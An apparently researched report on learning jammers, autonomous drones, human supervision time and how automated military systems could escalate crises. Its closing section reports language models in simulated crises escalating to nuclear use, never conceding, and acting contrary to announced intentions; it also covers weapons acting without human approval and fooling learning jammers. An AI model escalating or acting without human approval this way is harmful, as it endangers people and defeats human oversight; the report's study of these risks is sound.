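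In *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers*, Hazra and Harshan (2026) asked whether a victim can deceive a jammer that uses machine learning. Their jammer attacks one channel while watching the others for signs that the victim has escaped. The victim moves to a neighbour's channel, and both adjust their transmission power so that the energy on each channel looks almost unchanged. If the deception works, the jammer keeps attacking a channel that the victim no longer needs.

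Part of this experiment used real radio signals. Three small software-defined radios, placed less than a metre apart indoors, stood in for the victim, the neighbour and the jammer's receiver. Nobody transmitted any jamming. Hazra and Harshan trained four kinds of classifier on the recorded energies and tested whether the classifiers could detect the trick. They were right 56% to 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training them on labelled examples of the trick helped only slightly.

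This is good evidence that a jammer that measures only energy can be fooled. Hazra and Harshan's plots also show that the signal is visibly distorted when victim and neighbour transmit together, so a jammer that also examined the signal's shape might do better. Distance, movement and other users of the band would change the result too. *StormWave* (2026), which describes an open platform for testing interference over the air, lists learning-driven interference among its future work.

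### Military programmes and flight tests

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a project on learning jammers in 2010, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025). The project, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), targeted radio links, including those that set off roadside bombs. The goal was a network of jammers that would detect a new kind of link, learn to jam it and assess in the field whether the jamming had worked. Lockheed Martin did the original research.

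Two years later DARPA started the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) program to counter programmable radars whose behaviour is unknown in advance. BAE Systems worked on the algorithms and on tests for airborne equipment. Leidos developed software that Exelis, now part of L3Harris, worked to put into systems that protect aircraft.

In 2024 the US Air Force gave the Southwest Research Institute in Texas a $6.4 million contract for algorithms that group millions of radar pulses and pick out signals missing from the threat libraries. Military & Aerospace Electronics wrote in December 2025 that some cognitive tools were in use for testing and evaluation, but that "full integration and operational use has not happened yet". Sue Robertson, who directs the firm EW Defence, told ADBR in 2021 that industry often claims impressive results that look weaker under detailed analysis, especially for systems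 that identify signals.

The clearest recent claims of flight tests come from a manufacturer, L3Harris (2026), which announced in April 2026 that several drones carrying its Deceptor payload had taken part in a US Army experiment. According to the company, the drones detected and located radio threats, combined data from several sensors and jammed the threats. L3Harris called the capability autonomous but did not state whether a person had approved the jamming.

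L3Harris has also connected its DiSCO system, which combines spectrum measurements from many platforms, to Hivemind, Shield AI's software for flying aircraft without a pilot. In March 2026, L3Harris announced the companies' first step, a simulation that included real hardware. Several drones supplied data for a shared picture of the spectrum, and a drone running Hivemind used it to find safe areas and manoeuvre.

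On 16 July 2026, L3Harris announced the first flight test of DiSCO and Hivemind together, on a live range. Hivemind ran on a Green Wolf, an L3Harris drone equipped for detection and electronic attack. According to the company, the aircraft "detected, analyzed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention". The response it describes is a change of route, in which DiSCO supplied data on the threats and Hivemind directed the following drones through a safer area.

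The company does not report any jamming by aircraft in the July test. If its account is accurate, software chose a flight path on its own, which is a smaller step than choosing and starting an electronic attack. The April experiment did involve jamming, but the announcement gives no information about whether a person approved it. Neither announcement gives error rates, the number of threats or an independent assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how well the systems performed.

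Press reports have claimed that American jammers acted without human permission over Iran, but no official source has confirmed this. Admiral Cooper gave an assurance that people make the final decisions on "what to shoot", but this does not cover who or what switches on a jammer.

### Unfamiliar signals

A classifier trained on a fixed set of known emitters has to assign every signal to one of them. Its scores typically add up to 100%, so it might label a new radar "80% type A" merely because type A is the closest match. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) calls this a closed-set assumption and distinguishes it from open-set detection, which looks for signals that fit no known profile.

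Aissou and colleagues built an open-set detector to go with their simulated jammer. The detector draws a boundary around the examples of each known type of jamming. It makes two slightly altered copies of each new sample and creates a new category if both fall outside every boundary. If it classifies the two copies differently, it does not use the sample to redraw the categories. The detector was 20% more accurate against the learned jammer than the methods it was compared with.

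Such a method can detect that a signal is new, but not what it is for. An unfamiliar pulse could come from a missile battery or a new civilian radar. Training data may not help, because armed forces spend far more time at peace than at war, so most recordings come from peacetime. ADBR warns that this imbalance could distort the system's decisions. An opponent also has good reason to hide some of its radar's behaviour until a war begins.

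### Deliberate deception

An opponent can exploit whatever the software has learned to look for. Haigh mentions a 2017 study in which researchers put sticky notes on stop signs and fooled a model that recognised the signs. She blames a narrow set of training examples and considers more varied data the most effective remedy, though she accepts that no system is foolproof against an adversary.

An opponent can also exploit a jammer that learns during a mission, because the jammer estimates its success partly from signals that the opponent controls. If the jammer treats failed messages as a reward, the opponent could send false reports of failure and teach it to keep attacking an empty channel. In ADBR's example, an opponent with no missiles could switch on the L-band and X-band radars in the expected order to make the aircraft start its jammer, then record the result for its own library.

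### Jamming one's own side and civilians

The relation for J/S also applies to friendly receivers. If a friendly radio 4 kilometres from the 10-watt jammer is listening to a 1-watt transmitter 10 kilometres away on the same channel, the jamming arrives 62.5 times as strong as the signal. One precaution is to leave gaps in the jamming at frequencies that friendly forces use. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (2025) describes a bench test of noise with such gaps, to see whether it could disrupt a radar and spare a communication link. The researchers joined the signals in a laboratory combiner instead of sending them through the air. The precaution also depends on an accurate list of frequencies to spare. If a friendly unit changes channel without updating the list, the gap stays at the old frequency.

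A civilian satellite-navigation receiver is harder to protect because it only receives signals, so the jammer's sensors cannot detect it. The reward does not change when the receiver loses its position. Reinforcement learning trains the software to increase the reward, so it does not train the software to avoid harm that the designers left out of the reward. They could subtract a penalty for harm to known civilian users, but only if the system can estimate the effect on them.

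A simpler solution is to bar the jammer from certain frequencies, places or power levels, whatever its software has learned. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a rule of this kind. Its jammer avoids interfering with a band's licensed users, partly because of the legal risk. The researchers wrote this rule into their model, so the experiment does not show that a jammer would learn to avoid those users by itself.

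### When both sides learn

Reinforcement learning is harder against an opponent that also learns, because the opponent's responses keep changing. Sagduyu and colleagues warn that policies trained against a jammer that ignores the transmitter fail against a more sophisticated jammer that adapts. The jammer in their simulation reacted to the transmitter, but followed fixed rules. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) likewise tests a learning radar in simulation against jammers that follow three types of rule. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* lets both sides learn, also in simulation.

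A game with two channels shows why it is hard for a jammer to learn against a radio that is also learning. Suppose the jammer always attacks the channel that the radio used last. A radio that switches every turn escapes every time. Once the jammer's software learns this pattern, it attacks the channel that the radio did not use last and hits every time, until the radio's software changes its pattern. The only strategy that neither side can exploit is to choose between the channels at random with equal probability, and the jammer then succeeds half the time. Software that is still learning may take a long time to settle on that strategy or may keep cycling between patterns, and what it learned against one opponent may hurt it against the next.

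This makes it difficult to test how such systems will interact before they meet, which also matters for the risk of escalation. DARPA is sponsoring the Digital Radio Frequency Battlespace Emulator, a large virtual environment in which several radars and EW systems can interact. It can reveal harmful interactions between systems that engineers can model. They will rarely be able to model an opponent's current software, and if that software learns during the mission, even its designers will not have tested the version the jammer encounters.

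## Why jamming and rivalry move decisions into machines

Armed forces have two reasons to let machines decide. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so that nobody can steer the drone or approve its attack. Rivalry matters even when the link works, because a commander who waits for a person's approval may lose to one who doesn't. A more robust link would ease the pressure from jamming but not the fear of a faster opponent.

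### When the link fails

Ukraine's most common attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes how Russian units jam them. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within roughly 200 to 300 metres, while larger installations disrupt much wider areas.

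Suppose a pilot sends a drone at a lorry that carries a portable jammer. At 20 metres per second, the drone needs 15 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. Once the jamming drowns out the link, the pilot can no longer steer, and the drone follows its programming. The Kyiv Independent reports that some drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. A Ukrainian unit switches its jammer on and off, which can keep a drone that turns back in the same area until it runs out of fuel. A drone that flies on will probably miss a lorry that has moved.

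Onboard tracking lets an attack continue after jamming cuts the pilot's link. The pilot marks the lorry on the screen while the link still works, and software then follows it from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. According to CSIS, such software recognises targets in combat at an average range of about 1 kilometre. A pilot who marks the lorry at that distance does so 50 seconds before impact, and the jamming begins 35 seconds later. The pilot chose the target, but for the last 15 seconds can no longer steer or call off the attack, even if an ambulance stops beside the lorry.

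Long-range jamming may cut the link between a drone and its operator before any target is in view. Tracking software then has nothing to follow, so the drone must either abort the mission or find and choose a target by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this loss of communications the strongest military case for autonomy. It also warns that the risk of unintended attacks is highest when communications are lost, because nobody can recall the weapon.

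Jamming can also deprive a drone of satellite navigation. Ukrainian military intelligence has documented a Russian system, Susanin, that keeps a drone on its route by comparing the ground below with stored images, according to The Kyiv Independent. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes Ukrainian drones that recognise landmarks. This kind of navigation guides a drone to the right area but does not choose what it attacks.

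### Hit rates in Ukraine

CSIS's figures show why armies want onboard guidance. The last column is calculated from the success rates and roughly matches CSIS's own estimate that guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

| Who steers the final approach | Missions that succeed | Average drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, most small FPV missions | 10–15% | 7–10 |
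| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| Software, after the operator confirms the target | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

CSIS says guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, though the gain over a highly skilled pilot is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. These figures are estimates from interviews, some with drone companies, and Ukrainian forces often count a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* repeats a Russian Telegram channel's claim that the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone, has a success rate above 80%.

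Jamming also accounts for only part of the gain from onboard guidance, which would be attractive even without jammers. CSIS reports that commands and video can lag by two to three seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 64 kilometres per hour moves 36 to 53 metres. Hills also block radio signals, and pilots get tired.

AI guidance was still rare in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones that year, of which only 10,000, or about 0.5%, definitely used it. In June 2025 Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, listed evading jamming among the reasons Russia and Ukraine were racing to develop AI-guided drones, but judged that AI had not yet revolutionized the battlefield.

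Use has grown since then. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use began on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026. But in June 2026, Hunder wrote in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that pilots still flew most drones. CSIS also found that people still made the decision to attack, so the Ukrainian evidence mainly shows machines taking over the steering.

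### The ALMA trial

A Swedish trial in January 2026 went further by letting software choose among several possible targets. The trial used a low-cost loitering munition, a drone that searches an area before it attacks. The drone came from BAE Systems Bofors' Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme and ran software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, it searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among the targets it found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. The pilot only had to press a start button, but could still take over.

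Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) uses a winter flight at Karlskoga to explain how the company's software works. Tom's Hardware treats that flight as separate from Scaleout's public demonstration with BAE. The two may be the same event, because Scaleout told TechRadar that the BAE demonstration took place at −18 °C, the same temperature it gives for Karlskoga. The company calls the setting arctic, although Karlskoga is in central Sweden.

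The drone first detects vehicles in its camera image and classifies them. It then estimates the distance to each one from its apparent size:

distance = focal length × real width ÷ width in the image

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 metres wide that fills 30 pixels is 100 metres away. The software must already know the real width, so a wrong label also gives a wrong position. If it mistook a car 2 metres wide for this vehicle, it would overestimate the distance by half. Averaging many estimates reduced the error to 1 or 2 metres, according to Scaleout, but averaging would not correct a label that was wrong every time.

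A weighted formula then ranks the vehicles by criteria that people set before the mission. If the chosen vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to the vehicle's last known position and keeps searching. Once it finds the vehicle again, the software corrects the drone's course 30 to 50 times a second.

Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* calls this "full autonomy", but people had decided much in advance. Tom's Hardware reports that they set the parameters for attacking an armoured engineering vehicle, and Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. The software chose the object in the area that best fitted those instructions. That appears to meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, with the pilot on the loop.

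The trial is weaker evidence about jamming. Tom's Hardware says the drone did not need communications, but Amir reports that it stayed connected throughout. Scaleout admits that its detection models had difficulty in fog and gives no misidentification rate. NATO's backing was also modest, at 100,000 euros for a Scaleout project through an accelerator scheme, and Tom's Hardware reported no known procurement order.

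### Keeping the pilot connected

The most direct way to keep a pilot in control is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries video back and commands out, so a jammer has no radio link to attack. But the cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag. NATO Allied Command Transformation held a contest for ways to counter such drones, and several finalists used radar, which makes sense because there is no radio link for a receiver to pick up. The contest is a sign of military concern, but it does not show how many of these drones either side flies.

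Radios can also avoid jamming by changing frequency. CSIS reports that more than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones, made by the German company Quantum Systems, were in use in Ukraine, and that they switch frequency automatically when jammed. The American company Skydio had sent drones with fixed frequencies, which failed against Russian jamming. It developed a more resistant model and has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. These numbers are small compared with 2 million, but reconnaissance drones return from their missions, unlike most attack drones.

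Ukrainian and Russian pilots have also moved their video to higher frequencies. The Ukrainian unit interviewed by The Kyiv Independent can neither detect nor jam some of them. New equipment may take months to arrive. The unit's officer recalled waiting ten or eleven months for 12 devices that needed American chips, though he wanted around 150.

A relay drone shortens the distance the pilot's signal has to travel and can get it around hills. Its value against jamming depends on where the jammer is. Suppose a drone is 200 metres from a 10-watt jammer and 10 kilometres from its pilot's 1-watt transmitter. In free space with equal antenna gains, the jamming arrives 10 × (10,000 ÷ 200)² = 25,000 times as strong as the signal. A 1-watt relay 2 kilometres from the drone reduces the ratio to 1,000, which is probably still too high for an ordinary radio. CSIS adds that relays are not always available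 or reliable.

Jamming by Ukraine's own forces also frequently disrupts its drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces. Better coordination between units could reduce this interference without making the drones more autonomous.

### A game of delegation

Jamming therefore doesn't force an army to delegate the choice of target, but an army might still delegate it because it expects its opponent to. A simple game illustrates this reasoning with two states, A and B, that each decide whether to keep human approval for attacks or delegate them to machines. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

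| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping approval. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping approval. A does better by delegating in either case, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both delegate and get 2 when each would have got 3 if both had kept approval.

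Promises alone cannot solve this problem, because A gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that B will keep its own. An agreement would need a penalty for delegating that is larger than the 1 point gained.

Suppose that machines sometimes attack the wrong aircraft or a neutral country's troops, and that the expected harm from such accidents lowers a lone delegator's payoff from 4 to 2.5. A now does better to keep human approval if B keeps it, because 3 is more than 2.5, but A still prefers to delegate if B delegates. Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are therefore both stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone.

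Which of them occurs depends on what each state expects. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B keeps approval:

- A's expected payoff from keeping approval: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- A's expected payoff from delegating: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Keeping approval is better when 1.5p is greater than 1, so A must be more than two-thirds confident that B will keep it too. An agreement can now work by reassurance, without any penalty, if inspections or other evidence raise confidence above that level. Accidents would presumably also hurt the two states when both delegate. If accidents lowered the payoff for both delegating from 2 to 1.5, the required confidence would fall to one-half.

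Restraint can also survive in the original game if the states face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other did. Suppose each keeps approval until the other delegates, and then delegates for good. A state that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. It gains nothing by doing so if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But a state that expects to lose the war this month may care little about later rounds.

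In both versions, the payoffs depend on how harmful leaders believe accidents are. A government that trusts its software may still see a payoff of 4 where its rival sees 2.5. Ukraine also has reasons to delegate that have little to do with copying Russia. CSIS describes replacing soldiers with unmanned systems as an "existential necessity" for a country whose enemy has far more soldiers.

It is hard to be confident that a rival requires human approval, because that requirement may be only a software setting. The game leaves out the option real armies have to delegate some decisions to machines, such as shooting down missiles, and keep others for humans.

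### What armed forces write about speed

Expectations about a rival come partly from what its armed forces publish. In American texts, "speed" can refer to buying and fielding AI or to making decisions in combat. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for "wartime speed" in adopting AI. In 2016, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was writing about combat when it listed faster decisions in "time-critical operations" among the benefits of autonomy.

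Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, told Hunder that the side whose system has more data, interprets it better and proposes solutions will gain the advantage. He predicted a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. The system he has in mind would speed up analysis along the 1,200-kilometre front and send recommendations to human commanders.

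General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, wrote in a 2013 article on future war that information technology was narrowing the gaps in space and time between forces and their commanders. He argued that the pauses an enemy could exploit were disappearing and that fully robotic units might one day conduct operations independently.

China's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" but gives no timetable. Some Chinese military writers have gone further: Elsa Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* reports that they expect combat to eventually become too fast for human thinking. Articles by individual officers are not orders, and none of the texts quoted here instructs a commander to give up approval. A nervous rival could still lower its estimate of p because of them.

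### Fast engagements and slow wars

The game gives a lone delegator the highest payoff because it assumes that the faster side wins. That assumption is most plausible for a single engagement. If a missile is seconds away, a ship whose crew discusses the response at length will be hit, however good their decision would have been.

A campaign also depends on ammunition, aircraft, troops and repairs, so forces that decide faster may only reach the next shortage sooner. Hunder reports that Russian and Ukrainian troops launch thousands of drones a day at each other, and that drones have already shortened the time needed to plan and carry out a strike. Faster strikes had still not ended the full-scale war by its fifth year.

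Jamming or a missile in flight usually does not set a deadline for a political decision, such as whether to retaliate for a lost aircraft. A government can take a day to find out what happened. Saving seconds on the battlefield gives it no reason to decide sooner, let alone to hand the decision to a machine. The case for delegating the response to incoming missiles therefore does not by itself justify delegating decisions about a whole war.

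### Defences that fire by themselves

Navies and armies delegated some engagements to machines long before modern AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists as examples the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, the Aegis combat system on warships and the Patriot missile battery on land. Under defined conditions, each can select and attack a target without a person approving every shot.

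A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so the crew has to decide earlier, by switching the weapon to an automatic mode and setting limits on what it may attack. These limits might cover direction, speed, height and how long the mode stays on. The older systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can at least trace why an input produced a particular response.

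Limits of this kind work best when the target behaves distinctively. Few civilian objects fly low and straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. A lorry on a road has no comparable feature, so a drone that targets lorries has to identify them by appearance. Even in air defence, limits have not prevented every mistake, as the fatal Patriot accidents of 2003 showed.

The case for Phalanx also applies to a jammer that protects its own aircraft from an approaching missile, but not to one that patrols for hours and chooses which unfamiliar signals to disrupt.

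### How many seconds a supervisor needs

A person on the loop has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and stop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that US law guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. The group argues that a supervisor with less time rubber-stamps what the machine does. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that need to react faster.

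Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious error, but it is little time to judge a doubtful one. Horowitz and Kahn allowed 7 or 10 seconds for a single picture. Suppose a supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice an alert, 7 to understand the picture and 1 to press a button. A link delay of 2 or 3 seconds brings the total to 12 or 13.

A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 240 to 260 metres in that time, about the radius that a portable jammer protects. A supervisor who notices the mistake only as the drone enters the jammed area therefore cannot correct it in time. A jammer on a crewed aircraft has no link delay, but by the same estimate a mistaken transmission would last about ten seconds before anyone stopped it.

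The estimate is for one alert. If ten drones raise alerts together and each alert takes 10 seconds to check, one at a time, the last decision comes after 100 seconds. By then the last drone has flown 2 kilometres. Automation bias could make this worse.

Many attacks leave more time than this. In the ALMA trial, up to two minutes passed between the end of the search and the end of the mission. A supervisor with a working link could have checked the chosen vehicle several times before the drone dropped its explosive.

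## How automated systems could escalate a crisis

The main fear about automated systems in a crisis is that two of them will react to each other. In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly (2026) use the term "flash wars" for conflicts that run too fast for people to oversee. They are writing about attacks on computer networks, and they accept that fully autonomous warfare between AI systems is not currently possible. The following hypothetical case shows how the same argument could extend to jammers.

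### A chain of reactions

During a dispute over an island, a patrol aircraft from state A flies along the coast of state B with its jammer set to automatic. A coastal radar in B makes a routine switch to a waveform that is not in A's threat library. The jammer's software assigns the signal to its closest match, a missile-guidance radar, and starts jamming. B's air-defence software detects that it has lost part of its radar picture. Its designers assumed that jamming comes before an attack, so the software turns on B's real missile-guidance radars. A's jammer detects them and responds by jamming more frequencies at higher power.

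Neither government has ordered anything new, and each system has done what its designers intended. Neither side could test its system against the other's current software. The commanders learn of the exchange several rounds later, from reports that probably begin with what the other side did. A's commander would read that guidance radars tracked a patrol aircraft, and B's commander would read that an aircraft jammed the coastal radars.

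The escalation could stop at any step. A's software might classify the new signal as unknown and not respond, B's might wait for a second radar to confirm the threat, or either commander might dismiss the incident as a nuisance. Several things have to go wrong together for the crisis to escalate, and there are no public data on how often that happens.

### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

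A simple model separates the two things that matter here. Suppose that each response is k times as intense as the one before it and that a response comes every half second. Intensity could mean jamming power or the number of frequencies attacked. If the first action has intensity I₀, then after n responses the intensity is:

Iₙ = I₀ × kⁿ

| Time | Responses | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
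| 2 seconds | 4 | 0.41 × I₀ | I₀ | 2.1 × I₀ |
| 5 seconds | 10 | 0.11 × I₀ | I₀ | 6.2 × I₀ |
| 10 seconds | 20 | 0.01 × I₀ | I₀ | 38 × I₀ |

The response rule, k, determines whether the exchange grows, but faster responses leave people less time to intervene. If a supervisor took ten seconds to stop a mistaken transmission, the exchange would already have reached 38 times its first intensity. If the responses came once an hour, the same growth would take 20 hours under the same rule, and the two governments could talk in the meantime. With k = 0.8, high speed does no harm, because the exchange is almost over before the supervisor has understood it.

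The value of k can exceed 1 even if neither side designs its system to escalate. Suppose both sides program their systems to match the other side's actions exactly, but each system overestimates those actions by 20%. Then k is 1.2 instead of the intended 1. Designers may even prefer such errors, because missing a real attack seems worse than overreacting to a false alarm.

One restrained side can be enough to end the exchange. If A responds with 1.5 times the intensity it receives and B with 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the intensity by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the exchange dies out. If B responds with 0.8 times, the product is 1.2 and the exchange escalates. A does not know B's multiplier, and B may not know it either if its software learns during the mission.

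The model leaves out an important limit, the maximum power of each jammer. Once a jammer reaches it, the exchange either levels off or changes in kind, for example when one side fires a missile at the other's jammer. If a person must approve every missile, two jammers could reach full power within seconds and stay there, which would be alarming but not yet a battle. The risk of escalation therefore depends heavily on whether software can move from jamming to shooting without human approval.

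### Jamming as a signal

Jamming can seem a mild step, because it destroys nothing directly and can be switched off. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, describes a workshop that supports this view. Policy experts and scholars ranked possible responses to an AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region by how escalatory they seemed. They tended to place diplomacy and electronic warfare, often together, as the least escalatory, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics the most escalatory choice.

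These experts were ranking responses to an attack that had already begun. Jamming that begins in a tense but quiet week is harder to interpret, because air forces also jam radars to get bombers past them. Suppose B's analysts think there is a 1% chance that A will attack today. They expect A to jam the coastal radars on 90% of days when it attacks and on 5% of days when it doesn't. When jamming starts, the chance of an attack becomes:

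(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

An attack is still unlikely, but the estimate is 15 times what it was earlier that day. If A had jammed the radars on half of all peaceful days, the same calculation would give about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that how strongly jamming suggests an attack depends on how common it is in peacetime. Automatic jammers might make it more common and so less alarming. They would also make it easier for A to hide the start of a real attack among routine incidents.

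The jammed side has less information to correct its first guess because its radar can no longer show whether bombers are coming. It may not be sure that it is being jammed. Kunertova warns that complex AI systems make foreign interference hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure.

Jamming can also cut the channels that people need to calm the crisis. Tom Stefanick, in a chapter of Rugge's collection *The Global Race for Technological Superiority* (2019), describes electronic warfare as a fight to degrade the opponent's command and control by disrupting its data. Such disruption blocks orders to hold fire as well as orders to shoot. A captain who loses contact with headquarters has to rely on earlier orders, which may have been issued when tensions were higher. A hotline between the two governments helps only if each can still reach its own forces.

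### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known example of automated systems amplifying each other comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the findings of a joint inquiry that September.

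They traced the fall to a large investor that began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. A program kept the sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

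At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied soon after trading resumed. The regulators' account is incomplete, because US prosecutors later charged a trader in Britain, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His fake orders resemble spoofing in electronic warfare, since other firms' software responded to them as if they were real.

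The crash is good evidence that programs from different firms, each following a rule that made sense to its owner, can produce a result that none of the owners wanted. It also shows that a very short pause can be enough to stop it. But all the traders used the same exchange, which could halt them together, and nobody can do that to two rival armed forces. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades afterwards, whereas a missile strike can't be undone.

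### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The fatal Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq offer a military comparison. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery tried to identify the aircraft electronically but received no response. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's operators could not see the wider air picture.

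The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board noted in its 2005 review of Patriot's performance that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with dozens of batteries. That created millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board called for operators to be more involved and have more control.

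These two accidents show how an exchange might start, with a wrong classification and a crew that had little time or outside information. Nobody fired back, so they don't show how an exchange might grow. A third incident, on 24 March, came closer to showing this. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that hit the radar without injuring anyone. The system's routine action had triggered an attack, though a person decided to shoot.

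That exchange ended after one round, and the British and American governments never suspected a deliberate attack. As allies, they could investigate together. Two rivals would have to decide what had happened without trusting each other's account, perhaps while more signals arrived. However, the crews were already at war and expected missiles, so they may have been quicker to fire than crews in a crisis would be.

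### A wargame with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the American think tank RAND, describes a wargame used to look for this kind of escalation in an imagined future conflict in East Asia. People played both sides, whose armed forces had many autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This suggests that leaders might raise k on purpose to frighten the other side, which the model of two jammers leaves out. But the game's designers decided how its machines would behave, and a single game can show only that a path to escalation is conceivable, not how likely it is.

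### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments replace the human players with language models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented nations. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, all five escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict, and some games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback, which developers use to make models follow instructions. The five models are now several generations old.

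In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose at the same time. Each announced an intention and then chose an action from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

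In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession on the escalation ladder, but none ever did. After one side took a nuclear step, even just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was a final turn, after which the side that was behind would lose. It did not give the model less time to think, so the result does not support the worry about speed. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

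The game's rules gave the players a reason to escalate. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that conceded would lose ground unless its opponent conceded more. In the feedback model's terms, the scoring rewarded a k above 1.

Accidents in the game could also only escalate the conflict. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of landing one to three steps higher than the player had chosen, and the opponent was not told that this was unintended. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice through such accidents. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how Payne designed and interpreted this part of the game. The "twice as likely" in its title compares only two events with one.

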